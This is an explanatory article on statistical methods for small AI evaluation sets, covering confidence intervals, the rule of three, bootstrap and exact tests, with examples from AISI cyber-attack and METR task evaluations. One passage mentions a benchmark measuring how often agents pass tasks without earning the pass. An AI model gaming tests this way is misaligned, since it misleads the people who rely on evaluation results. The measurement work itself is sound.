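# Small evaluation sets for AI behaviour: statistical tests, merged outcome categories and self-reports

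## What a small evaluation set can and cannot show

An AI evaluation is a test in which researchers give a model questions or tasks and grade its outputs. Developers and governments use the results to judge what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. Many evaluations use only ten to a hundred graded outputs, so chance alone can change a score substantially. Here, an *item* is one question, task or prompt in the evaluation set, and a *run* is one attempt by a model at an item. Evaluators can run the same item many times.

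### Three successes in ten runs

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so.

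Three successes in ten runs give an observed success rate of 30%. The true rate is the share of successes over an endless series of runs under the same conditions. The difference between the two due to chance is called *sampling error*, and it can be large with only ten runs. If the true rate were exactly 30% and the runs were independent, a set of ten would contain exactly three successes only 27% of the time. It would contain five or more 15% of the time, and none 3% of the time. The true rate could also be far from 30%. A model with a true rate of 10% would get three or more successes in 7% of such sets, and a model with a true rate of 60% would get three or fewer in 5.5%.

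The three successes show that the model can complete the attack, and one would have been enough. Ten failures would not have shown that it can't, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Suppose an older model completes the same attack 10% of the time, and a researcher asks whether the new one beats that rate. The *p-value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real difference. For three successes in ten runs it is 7%, the chance that a model with a true rate of 10% succeeds at least three times. By convention, researchers declare a difference when the p-value is below 5%, which here requires at least four successes. The *false positive rate* is how often a test declares a difference where none exists, and for this test it is 1.3%. *Power* is how often a test detects a real difference of a given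 size. If the new model's true rate is 30%, the power is 35%, so the test would miss a tripling of the success rate in about two evaluations out of three. With 50 runs, the test would require at least ten successes, and its power to detect the same difference would be 96%.

Besides missing real effects, a study with low power makes the effects it does detect look larger than they are. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both problems. In the ten-run test, for example, a result is significant only if there are four or more successes. If a model's true success rate is 30%, every significant result therefore reports a rate of at least 40%.

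A p-value also doesn't show how big a difference is. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that a result with a p-value below 5% need not be real, large or clinically important, so it recommends confidence intervals. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method meant to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For 3 successes in 10, one standard method, the Wilson interval, gives roughly 11% to 60%. The 95% describes the method's long-run record, not the probability that the true rate lies between 11% and 60%, although people often read it that way. A method's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which its interval actually contains the true value, and this can be lower than the stated 95%.

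*WordPolo* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, provides a rare test of such intervals because it ran four models on 50 puzzles and then on 1,500. Three of the models scored within their small-set intervals on the large set. The fourth, a version of Qwen 3, solved 36% of the 50 puzzles, with an interval of 24% to 50%, but 18% of the 1,500. A 95% method should miss occasionally, but this miss is large. If the 50 puzzles were a random draw, a model with a true rate of 18% would solve 18 or more of the 50 about once in 500 tries. Either the model was very lucky or the small set was not a fair sample of the large one.

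Success or failure is a *binary* outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on this measure because it completed no attacks. AISI also counted steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 while Opus 4.6, the runner-up, averaged 16. A step count with this many levels is close to a *continuous* outcome, such as time or cost, which can take any value in a range. With an *ordinal* outcome, graders sort outputs into ordered categories, such as refuses, partly complies and complies, without assuming that the gaps between the categories are equal.

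### Which population a result covers

Ten runs of "The Last Ones" repeat a single item, so they are evidence about how often this model completes this simulation, but almost none about how it would perform on other networks. The same model failed to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower".

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed items in the set, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar items. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider intervals because the choice of items adds random variation. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

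Repeated runs of the same tasks add less information about general performance when success varies more between tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents on software tasks, runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Where a model always fails, the sixth run adds little to the first, so an evaluator who wants to know about tasks in general needs more tasks.

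*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the claim determines what counts as an independent observation. Claiming that a tool will work in another office requires running the whole procedure there. Adding benchmark items only makes the answer to the original question more precise.

### The central limit theorem

Most published error bars rest on the central limit theorem. Take the average of many independent results from the same source, and imagine repeating the whole exercise again and again. The averages will pile up in a bell-shaped normal curve around the true mean, whatever the individual results look like. For $N$ results with true mean $\mu$, finite variance $\sigma^2$ and observed average $\hat{\mu}$, the theorem states that

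$$\sqrt{N}\,(\hat{\mu}-\mu)\;\xrightarrow{d}\;\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\quad\text{as } N\to\infty.$$

The arrow means that the distribution on the left approaches the normal curve on the right as $N$ grows. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

The central limit theorem describes the limit as $N\to\infty$ and puts no bound on the error that remains at $N=10$. Ten pass-or-fail runs can produce only eleven different success rates, so a bell curve approximates their distribution poorly, especially when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%.

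In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to test how often different types of interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and generated 200 artificial datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but 100 items was the largest size they tried, and many real evaluations are smaller. A large benchmark does not always solve the problem, because the theorem in this form assumes that all results are independent and come from the same distribution. Bowyer and colleagues point out that results from different sub-tasks do not meet this assumption.

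### Why the sets stay small

Older benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, many of which are now too easy to distinguish strong models from one another. Harder and more realistic tasks cost far more to write and grade. Bowyer and colleagues cite a dataset of 510 annotated contracts that required the work of law students and experienced attorneys and cost an estimated $2 million. They also cite three smaller sets. AIME, a mathematics competition, has 15 problems, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. FrontierMath, which more than 60 expert mathematicians helped to write, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than 3 problems.

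Running the tests is expensive too. AISI allowed each attempt at "The Last Ones" up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and gave most models between 5 and 15 attempts. METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks per model, partly because people must check suspicious runs by hand. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) calls the full datasets prohibitively expensive and samples from them instead, which leaves 95% intervals as wide as plus or minus 14 percentage points. When the behaviour is rare, an evaluator may also collect thousands of outputs and find only a handful of the events that matter.

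A large evaluation set can still contain too few tasks that are hard enough to measure a strong model. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five would take a human 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported in May 2026. METR uses the suite to estimate a *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The short tasks helped very little in measuring so strong a model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks of under four minutes. Since it also succeeded on 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour, those 82 tasks add almost nothing to the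 estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a similar weakness in AISI's own suite, where estimates for long tasks depend on just six items.

### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Error bars ought to be routine with sets this small, but they are not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, drawn from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

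Later authors quote the figure loosely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives it as the share of papers that report any statistics, which is too broad because an average is a statistic and nearly every benchmark paper prints one. Bean and colleagues at one point write "any statistical testing", which is too narrow because papers with error bars and no test also counted. The figure itself is also uncertain. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the categorical questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. None of this makes it likely that the true share is near half.

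Arawjo found almost no guidance on reporting uncertainty for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and wrote software to fill the gap. The software does not print any statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would print none for AISI's ten runs.

### Sampling error and bias

More runs and items reduce sampling error but not *bias*, which is error that pushes every repetition of a study in the same direction. A thousand runs of "The Last Ones" would estimate the model's success rate on that simulation to within about three percentage points. But the simulated network would still be an easier target than many real networks, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The limit of 100 million tokens creates a bias in the opposite direction, since AISI found that performance was still rising when the budget ran out.

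The choice of items is a common source of bias. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items solely from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. AIME problems, for example, are written for students without calculators and use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers. If the items were in a model's training data, its score will be too high on every run.

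METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that estimates can become more precise and still depend on which tasks were chosen. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer. The intervals for recent models narrowed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed, rising 55% for GPT-5 and falling 57% for one version of GPT-4. Random noise accounts for some of that change, and most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals. But METR also thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. If so, the two suites measure slightly different things, and an interval computed from either suite doesn't include that difference.

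Graders can introduce bias too. Many evaluators now use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or classifies other models' outputs, and such judges tend to favour long or confident answers. A significance test does not correct for biased grades. Arawjo warns that if the judge grades one model's style more favourably, a correctly computed p-value can make a nonexistent difference look highly significant.

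## Error bars for a single success rate

The Wilson interval for Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attacks is roughly 11% to 60%. Other standard methods give different limits for the same ten runs, and the methods disagree most when a model always succeeds or always fails. The four methods that cover most of current practice all assume that the runs are independent and share one true success rate. Repeated answers to the same question break that assumption. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that accounted for this repetition were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

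### Four formulas

Suppose a model succeeds in $k$ of $N$ runs, so that its observed rate is $\hat p = k/N$. Over many repetitions, the observed rate varies around the true rate $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The textbook interval, which statisticians call the *Wald* interval, puts the observed rate in place of the unknown true one:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

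For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96, because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. With three successes in ten, the square root is 0.145 and the interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%.

The *Wilson* interval, which dates from 1927, also uses the normal curve but avoids that substitution. It contains every rate $p$ that lies within $z$ standard deviations of the observed rate, with the standard deviation calculated from $p$ itself. The limits are therefore the two solutions of $(\hat p-p)^2 = z^2p(1-p)/N$, a quadratic equation in $p$:

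$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

The centre of this interval is closer to 50% than the observed rate is. It is about the success rate the evaluator would get after adding two successes and two failures to the data. For three successes in ten trials, the observed rate is 30% and the centre is 35.6%.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) did without the normal curve. Their interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible count. The lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

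$$\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{N-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{N-j}=0.025$$

When $k=0$ the lower limit is 0%, and when $k=N$ the upper limit is 100%. SciPy, a widely used Python library, labels this interval "exact".

The fourth method is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible true rates, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After $k$ successes in $N$ runs, the posterior is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$, which is the $\text{Beta}(k+1,\,N-k+1)$ distribution. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and the prior.

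The table gives all four intervals for three successes in ten runs and for none in twenty.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.6% to 58.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.7% to 65.2% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The Wald interval for zero successes has no width, because the formula multiplies by an observed rate of zero. Taken literally, the interval after twenty failures would prove that the model can never succeed. The interval also has no width when the observed rate is 100%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures, gives the example of 180 failures in 180 outputs, for which the Wald interval is 100% to 100% and the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%. Wald limits can also be impossible values. With twenty runs, the lower limit is below 0% for one, two or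 three successes.

Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in two real evaluations: a 15-problem AIME set and a 20-question test from the software company LangChain, in which models spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents pass tasks without earning the pass, uses Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are close to zero.

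### When a behaviour never appears

Safety evaluators often test for behaviour that they hope not to see, so zero is a common result. A simple calculation shows how much it rules out. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ runs without a single event is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that keeps this chance at 5% or more satisfies

$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

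For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p\approx 3/N$. This is the *rule of three*: after $N$ runs without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/N$. For 100 runs, the rule gives 3% and the exact solution is 2.95%. For twenty runs, the rule gives 15% and the exact solution is 13.9%. Both twenty-run limits are lower than the 16% to 17% in the table because the table's intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while these limits allow the whole 5% on the upper side. A one-sided limit is reasonable when the only question is how high the rate could be.

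If a behaviour doesn't appear in twenty runs, the result supports the claim that it occurs less than about one time in seven. Supporting a claim of less than 1% takes about 300 runs without the behaviour, and a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Such low rates matter when a model has many users. A behaviour with a rate of 0.1% would appear about 1,000 times in a million uses, and twenty test runs would miss it 98% of the time.

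The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) measured how models respond to a single scenario under different deployment conditions, with 30 runs in each. In one condition, Claude showed one of the study's indicators in 0 of 30 runs (Wilson interval 0% to 11.4%). In another, the interval for the same indicator was 55.6% to 85.8%, which corresponds to 22 of 30 runs. An evaluator who saw only the first condition could have reported, with a correct interval, that the response was rare.

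The Bayesian method can give a probability for the true rate even when no events were observed. With a uniform prior and no events in twenty runs, there is a 34% probability that the true rate exceeds 5%. But the uniform prior put that probability at 95% before the first run, which is a strange starting point for a behaviour that nobody expects to be common. The choice of prior matters less as the number of runs grows.

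### Why an exact interval can be too wide

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies, whatever that rate is. Its coverage is usually well above 95% because counts are whole numbers.

With ten runs and a true rate of 30%, a method has at least 95% coverage if the counts whose intervals exclude the true rate have a total probability of at most 5%. Clopper and Pearson's method is stricter and allows at most 2.5% at each end. Zero successes has a probability of 2.8%, so the interval for that count must include 30%. Six or more successes have a probability of 4.7%, which is also above the limit, so only the intervals for seven or more can exclude 30%. Those counts have a probability of 1.1%, which makes the coverage 98.9%.

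At the same true rate, the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals both exclude that rate when there are zero successes or at least six, so their coverage is 92.4%. The Wald interval's coverage is only 84%. The coverage of all these methods rises and falls abruptly as the true rate changes. Wilson's fluctuates around 95%, while Clopper-Pearson's never falls below 95%.

Whether the guarantee justifies the extra width depends on what the interval is for. Agresti and Coull argued against it in *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions* (1998). In their view, coverage should be close to 95% on average over the rates that might occur, and an occasional dip below 95% matters less than intervals that are nearly always too wide. Bowyer and colleagues cite them in recommending Wilson over Clopper-Pearson. They also mention a link between the exact and Bayesian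 methods that Thulin (2014) described. The lower Clopper-Pearson limit comes from a Beta distribution with one success fewer than the uniform-prior posterior, and the upper limit from one with one failure fewer, so each limit lies further out than its Bayesian counterpart.

The argument from averages suits a researcher who reports hundreds of scores. It is weaker for a developer who must show that one dangerous behaviour is rarer than some threshold. That developer is estimating a single true rate, and the approximate interval may cover that rate less often than its stated confidence level. The exact limit is the better choice in this case, even though it makes the interval wider.

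### Testing the methods on simulated data

An evaluator never learns a model's true success rate, so the only way to check coverage is to choose true rates and calculate or simulate the results. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, with true rates drawn from the uniform distribution. Across five random seeds, coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Wald and bootstrap intervals fell short of the 95% target at every size. Wald coverage was highest at 100 items, where it reached 92.5%. Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to 95% even in the smallest sets.

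In their set-up, average coverage can be calculated directly for the smaller sizes. For Wald intervals, it is about 50% with three items and 77% with ten. With three items, two of the four possible scores give an interval of zero width, which can't contain the true rate.

The size of the coverage shortfall at 100 items depends heavily on how the true rates are chosen. When every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely too. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 then make up 2% of the datasets, and the Wald interval misses the true rate in all of them, which accounts for most of the gap between 92.5% and 95%. With 100 items, coverage is 94.3% for a model with a true rate of 50%, which is close to the intended 95%, but only 87% for a model with a true rate of 2%.

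The same choice favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the two match, the average coverage of a 95% credible interval must be exactly 95%. The method's success in the main experiment is therefore no evidence that it works when the true rates are distributed differently. Wilson's result is more informative because the method uses no prior, although its limits are usually so close to the uniform-prior limits that the two methods tend to do well in the same cases.

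Bowyer and colleagues reply with further simulations in which the prior is wrong. They drew true rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17% but analysed the data with a uniform prior. The credible intervals were too wide in small sets, though this problem shrank quickly with more data, and their coverage generally did not fall below that of Wald intervals. Results were similar when they fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 datasets for each.

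The uniform-prior interval works well for ordinary capability benchmarks, but that doesn't extend to rare behaviour. Because the method treats successes and failures alike, Bowyer and colleagues' test at a 95% success rate also covers a 5% rate, but they tested nothing more extreme. At lower rates the interval can fail badly. With ten runs and a true rate of 2%, a single success raises the lower limit to 2.3%, above the true rate, so coverage is only 82%. With twenty runs and a true rate of 0.1%, coverage is zero, because the lower limit is 0.12% even when there are no successes. Bowyer and colleagues' code calculates this version of the interval, which cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior. An evaluator of rare behaviour should use an interval that starts at zero when there are no events. One option is the *highest-density interval*, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior.

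Arawjo tested rates closer to the extremes, using twelve true rates from 2% to 98% and simulating 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and dataset size. He also included the *Jeffreys* interval, a Beta posterior whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The results below are for pass-or-fail scores and a target coverage of 95%.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting | Average width in percentage points |
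|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

Ten runs at a true rate of 2% would produce the worst Wald figure. Such a set contains no successes 82% of the time, and the Wald interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the truth. Wald intervals did better in that test, with an average coverage of 90.6%, against 95.8% for Wilson.

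Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, but Arawjo didn't choose it because it is Bayesian and he wanted his software to use one approach throughout. Wilson's lowest coverage at the success rates he tried was 90.8%, but it can be lower at other rates. With ten runs and a true rate of 1.7%, coverage falls to 84%, because even a single success puts the lower limit at 1.8%, just above the true rate. Only the Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees that coverage never falls below the nominal level.

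### Bootstrap intervals and numeric scores

Many evaluation tools compute error bars with the *bootstrap* instead of a formula. The software draws $N$ results at random from the $N$ observed ones, allowing repeats, and records the average. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The method works for almost any kind of score and doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution.

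But bootstrap resamples can contain only results the evaluator has already seen. If a model fails twenty times out of twenty, every resample consists of twenty failures, and the interval has zero width, like Wald's. For three successes in ten, the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 60%, which includes a rate of zero even though the three successes rule it out.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for large evaluations, uses Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail scores and also offers a simple bootstrap and a corrected form, BCa. It describes the simple form as potentially biased in small samples and BCa as having better coverage. In Arawjo's simulations, the correction made no difference to coverage for pass-or-fail scores, which averaged 82.4% with BCa. For scores on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, it raised average coverage from 90.7% to 91.8%.

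*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents another software package that uses Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for pass-or-fail scores and the bootstrap for continuous ones. Chandrahas checked the bootstrap on 200 simulated datasets and found coverage within the expected range. With 200 datasets, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval could fall anywhere from about 92% to 98% by chance, so the check could easily miss a shortfall of two or three points.

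For numeric scores, Arawjo recommends a *logit-transformed t-interval*. The *t-interval* is the Wald interval with a multiplier larger than 1.96, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few results. The logit transformation converts the average score $m$, on a scale from 0 to 1, into its log-odds, $\ln\left(m/(1-m)\right)$. The software calculates the interval on the log-odds scale and converts the limits back, so neither can fall below 0 or above 1. If all the scores are identical, the interval would have no width, so the software uses Clopper-Pearson instead.

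On continuous scores, this method's coverage averaged 95.1% and never fell below 90.4%. The ordinary t-interval averaged 91.4%, with a low of 37.6%. Arawjo's tests included difficult cases such as scores that are zero 70% of the time, which can occur when a model refuses most requests. On ratings from 1 to 5, the simple bootstrap came much closer to the target, averaging 93.5% overall and 94.6% at 100 items. His advice to avoid bootstrap intervals below 100 items is therefore best supported for pass-or-fail scores and less urgent for ratings.

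### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, argues for the textbook formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population. He recommends that researchers calculate a standard error from the central limit theorem, print it beneath each score, and take 1.96 standard errors either side of the score as a 95% interval. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

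Miller's condition is that the evaluation has "a large number of questions", but he doesn't say how many are enough. He suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, but that figure comes from calculating how many are needed to detect a three-point difference between two models, not how many make the interval accurate. One of his invented examples uses HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions.

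Bowyer and colleagues accept that the theorem works well for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. The full title of their paper limits the warning to evaluations "With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints", but they deny that any fixed number separates safe from unsafe use. An evaluator can't easily tell in advance whether a set is large enough, because that depends on the true rate as well as the number of items. They therefore argue for defaulting to a method that works at every size, such as Wilson intervals, which take one line of code.

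That argument is hard to rebut for the simple case of one model and independent pass-or-fail results. Using Wilson on a large set has no downside. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) compares the two intervals for a classifier that scores about 88% on 300 cases. Wald gives 84.3% to 91.7% and Wilson gives 83.8% to 91.2%, so each limit differs by half a percentage point. In Miller's HumanEval example, the limits differ by less than one point. The choice matters much more for small sets and for rates near 0% or 100%.

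Miller's approach is easier to justify outside that simple case. Unlike the Wilson formula, Miller's formula handles fractional scores, for which its pass-or-fail version overstates the error, and it extends to related questions and to comparisons on shared items. Bowyer and colleagues agree that ready-made alternatives are scarce for such data and propose Bayesian models, which require the evaluator to specify how the results depend on one another.

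## Comparing two separate sets of runs

Evaluators often want to know whether one model outperforms another or whether a model changed after further training. Two sets of runs are separate when no run in one corresponds to a particular run in the other, as when two models each attack the same simulated network ten times. When both models answer the same list of questions, the results are paired by question, and McNemar's test uses that pairing.

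Suppose a new model completes an attack in 4 of 10 runs and an older model in 0 of 10. The p-value is 0.025 with the uncorrected chi-squared test, 0.042 with Barnard's test, 0.087 with Fisher's exact test and 0.094 with the Yates-corrected chi-squared test. All four are calculated correctly, but only the first two are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Fisher's exact test

The results form a table with two rows and two columns:

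| | Completed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Older model | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The row and column totals are the table's *margins*, and Fisher's test treats all of them as fixed. If the two models are equally good, the results are like shuffling 20 cards, one for each outcome, with four marked "completed" and sixteen marked "failed", and dealing ten to each model.

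Once the margins are fixed, the number of successes for the new model, $a$, determines the other three cells. The probability of each table is

$$P(a)=\frac{\binom{10}{a}\binom{10}{4-a}}{\binom{20}{4}}.$$

The denominator counts the 4,845 ways to choose which four of the 20 runs are successes. The numerator counts the ways that give $a$ of them to the new model. Only five tables are possible:

| New model's successes | Older model's successes | Ways | Probability |
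|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 210 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 24.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 2,025 | 41.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 1,200 | 24.8% |
| 0 | 4 | 210 | 4.3% |

The observed table has a probability of 0.043, and no table favours the new model more strongly, so 0.043 is the one-sided p-value. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in favour of the older model, which brings the p-value to 0.087.

When the groups differ in size, the two ends of the distribution no longer match, and a two-sided p-value can be calculated in more than one way. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, recommends doubling the one-sided value. A common alternative adds to the one-sided value only the probabilities of tables at the other end that are at least as far from the expected count as the observed table. For 6 successes in 19 runs against 1 in 21, doubling gives 0.067 and the alternative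 gives 0.040. An evaluator with unequal groups should say which rule the software used.

Some evaluation software runs a version of Fisher's test under another name. The *evalci* package by Chandrahas offers a label-shuffle permutation test for separate sets of results, which repeatedly reassigns the pooled results to the two models at random. With pass-or-fail results, shuffling keeps the group sizes and the total number of passes fixed, as Fisher's test does. When the two groups are the same size, the p-value approaches Fisher's as the number of shuffles grows.

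### The chi-squared test and Yates's correction

The chi-squared test compares the observed counts with the counts expected if both models had the same success rate. Four successes in 20 runs would give each model an expected two successes and eight failures. Every cell in the example differs from its expected count by two, so

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}=\frac{4}{2}+\frac{4}{2}+\frac{4}{8}+\frac{4}{8}=5.$$

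The p-value is the area beyond 5 under a chi-squared curve with one degree of freedom, which is 0.025. This can be a poor approximation when the table is small, because the statistic can then take only a few values, whereas the curve is smooth.

In 1934 Yates proposed subtracting one half from each deviation before squaring it. This correction lowers the statistic to 2.81 and raises the p-value to 0.094. Yates wanted to approximate Fisher's test, which was laborious to calculate by hand, and the corrected p-value is usually close to Fisher's. *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test* (2010) gives the example of 8 successes in 13 against 3 in 13, where the uncorrected p-value is 0.047, the corrected one is 0.112 and Fisher's is 0.111. Any computer can now run Fisher's test directly, so there is little reason to use the correction.

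The uncorrected test can be badly wrong when the groups differ in size and the behaviour is rare. Suppose a new model misbehaves once in 5 runs and an older one never does in 50. The uncorrected p-value is 0.0014, which looks like very strong evidence of a difference, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.09. If both models misbehaved at a rate of one run in 55, this result would occur 3.4% of the time, so the p-value can't be as low as 0.0014.

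### Letting the number of successes vary

Nobody decided in advance that the 20 runs would contain four successes. Fisher's test is a *conditional* test because it considers only tables with the observed total. An *unconditional* exact test considers every result that two sets of ten runs could produce, which makes 121 tables instead of five. If both models have the same true success rate $p$, the probability of $x$ successes for one and $y$ for the other is

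$$\binom{10}{x}\binom{10}{y}p^{x+y}(1-p)^{20-x-y}.$$

Barnard proposed a test of this kind in 1945. In the version now commonly used, software ranks all the tables by the *score statistic*, which is the difference in success rates divided by its estimated standard error. It then adds the probabilities of all the tables at least as extreme as the observed one. The square of the score statistic is the uncorrected chi-squared value.

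That sum depends on the shared rate $p$, which is unknown. In the example, the sum is 0.030 if $p$ is 20%, 0.040 if it is 40% and 0.042 if it is 50%. Barnard's test uses the highest value over all possible rates, so its p-value is 0.042. The true chance of a result this extreme is therefore never more than 0.042, but it can be well above the chi-squared figure of 0.025.

Boschloo's test works the same way but ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values. Its p-value is never higher than Fisher's. For any given total, Fisher's p-value is 0.087 or less at most 8.7% of the time, so the same limit holds when the total varies. In the example, Boschloo's test counts the same tables as Barnard's and also gives 0.042.

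The *mid-p value* makes Fisher's test less conservative by counting only half the probability of the observed result. It is still a conditional method. Halving the one-sided value of 0.043 and then doubling it for a two-sided test gives 0.043 again. Some analysts halve only the probability of the observed table and count that of its mirror image in full, which gives 0.065.

The table below compares the tests on the example and on a pair of results from AISI's cyber evaluations.

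| Test | 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected chi-squared | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| Barnard (score statistic) | 0.042 | 0.26 |
| Boschloo | 0.042 | 0.26 |
| Mid-p (doubled one-sided value) | 0.043 | 0.22 |
| Fisher | 0.087 | 0.37 |
| Yates-corrected chi-squared | 0.094 | 0.37 |

### Why Fisher's test rarely gives false positives

A researcher who declares a difference whenever Fisher's p-value is below 0.05 will make false claims in fewer than 5% of studies. With ten runs per group and four successes in total, the only possible two-sided p-values are 0.087, 0.58 and 1. The example, with all four successes in one group, is the most extreme split and gives 0.087, so no split of four successes could be significant. With five successes, a split of five to none gives 0.033 and the next most extreme split gives 0.30, so when there is no real difference, the chance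 of a false claim is 3.3%.

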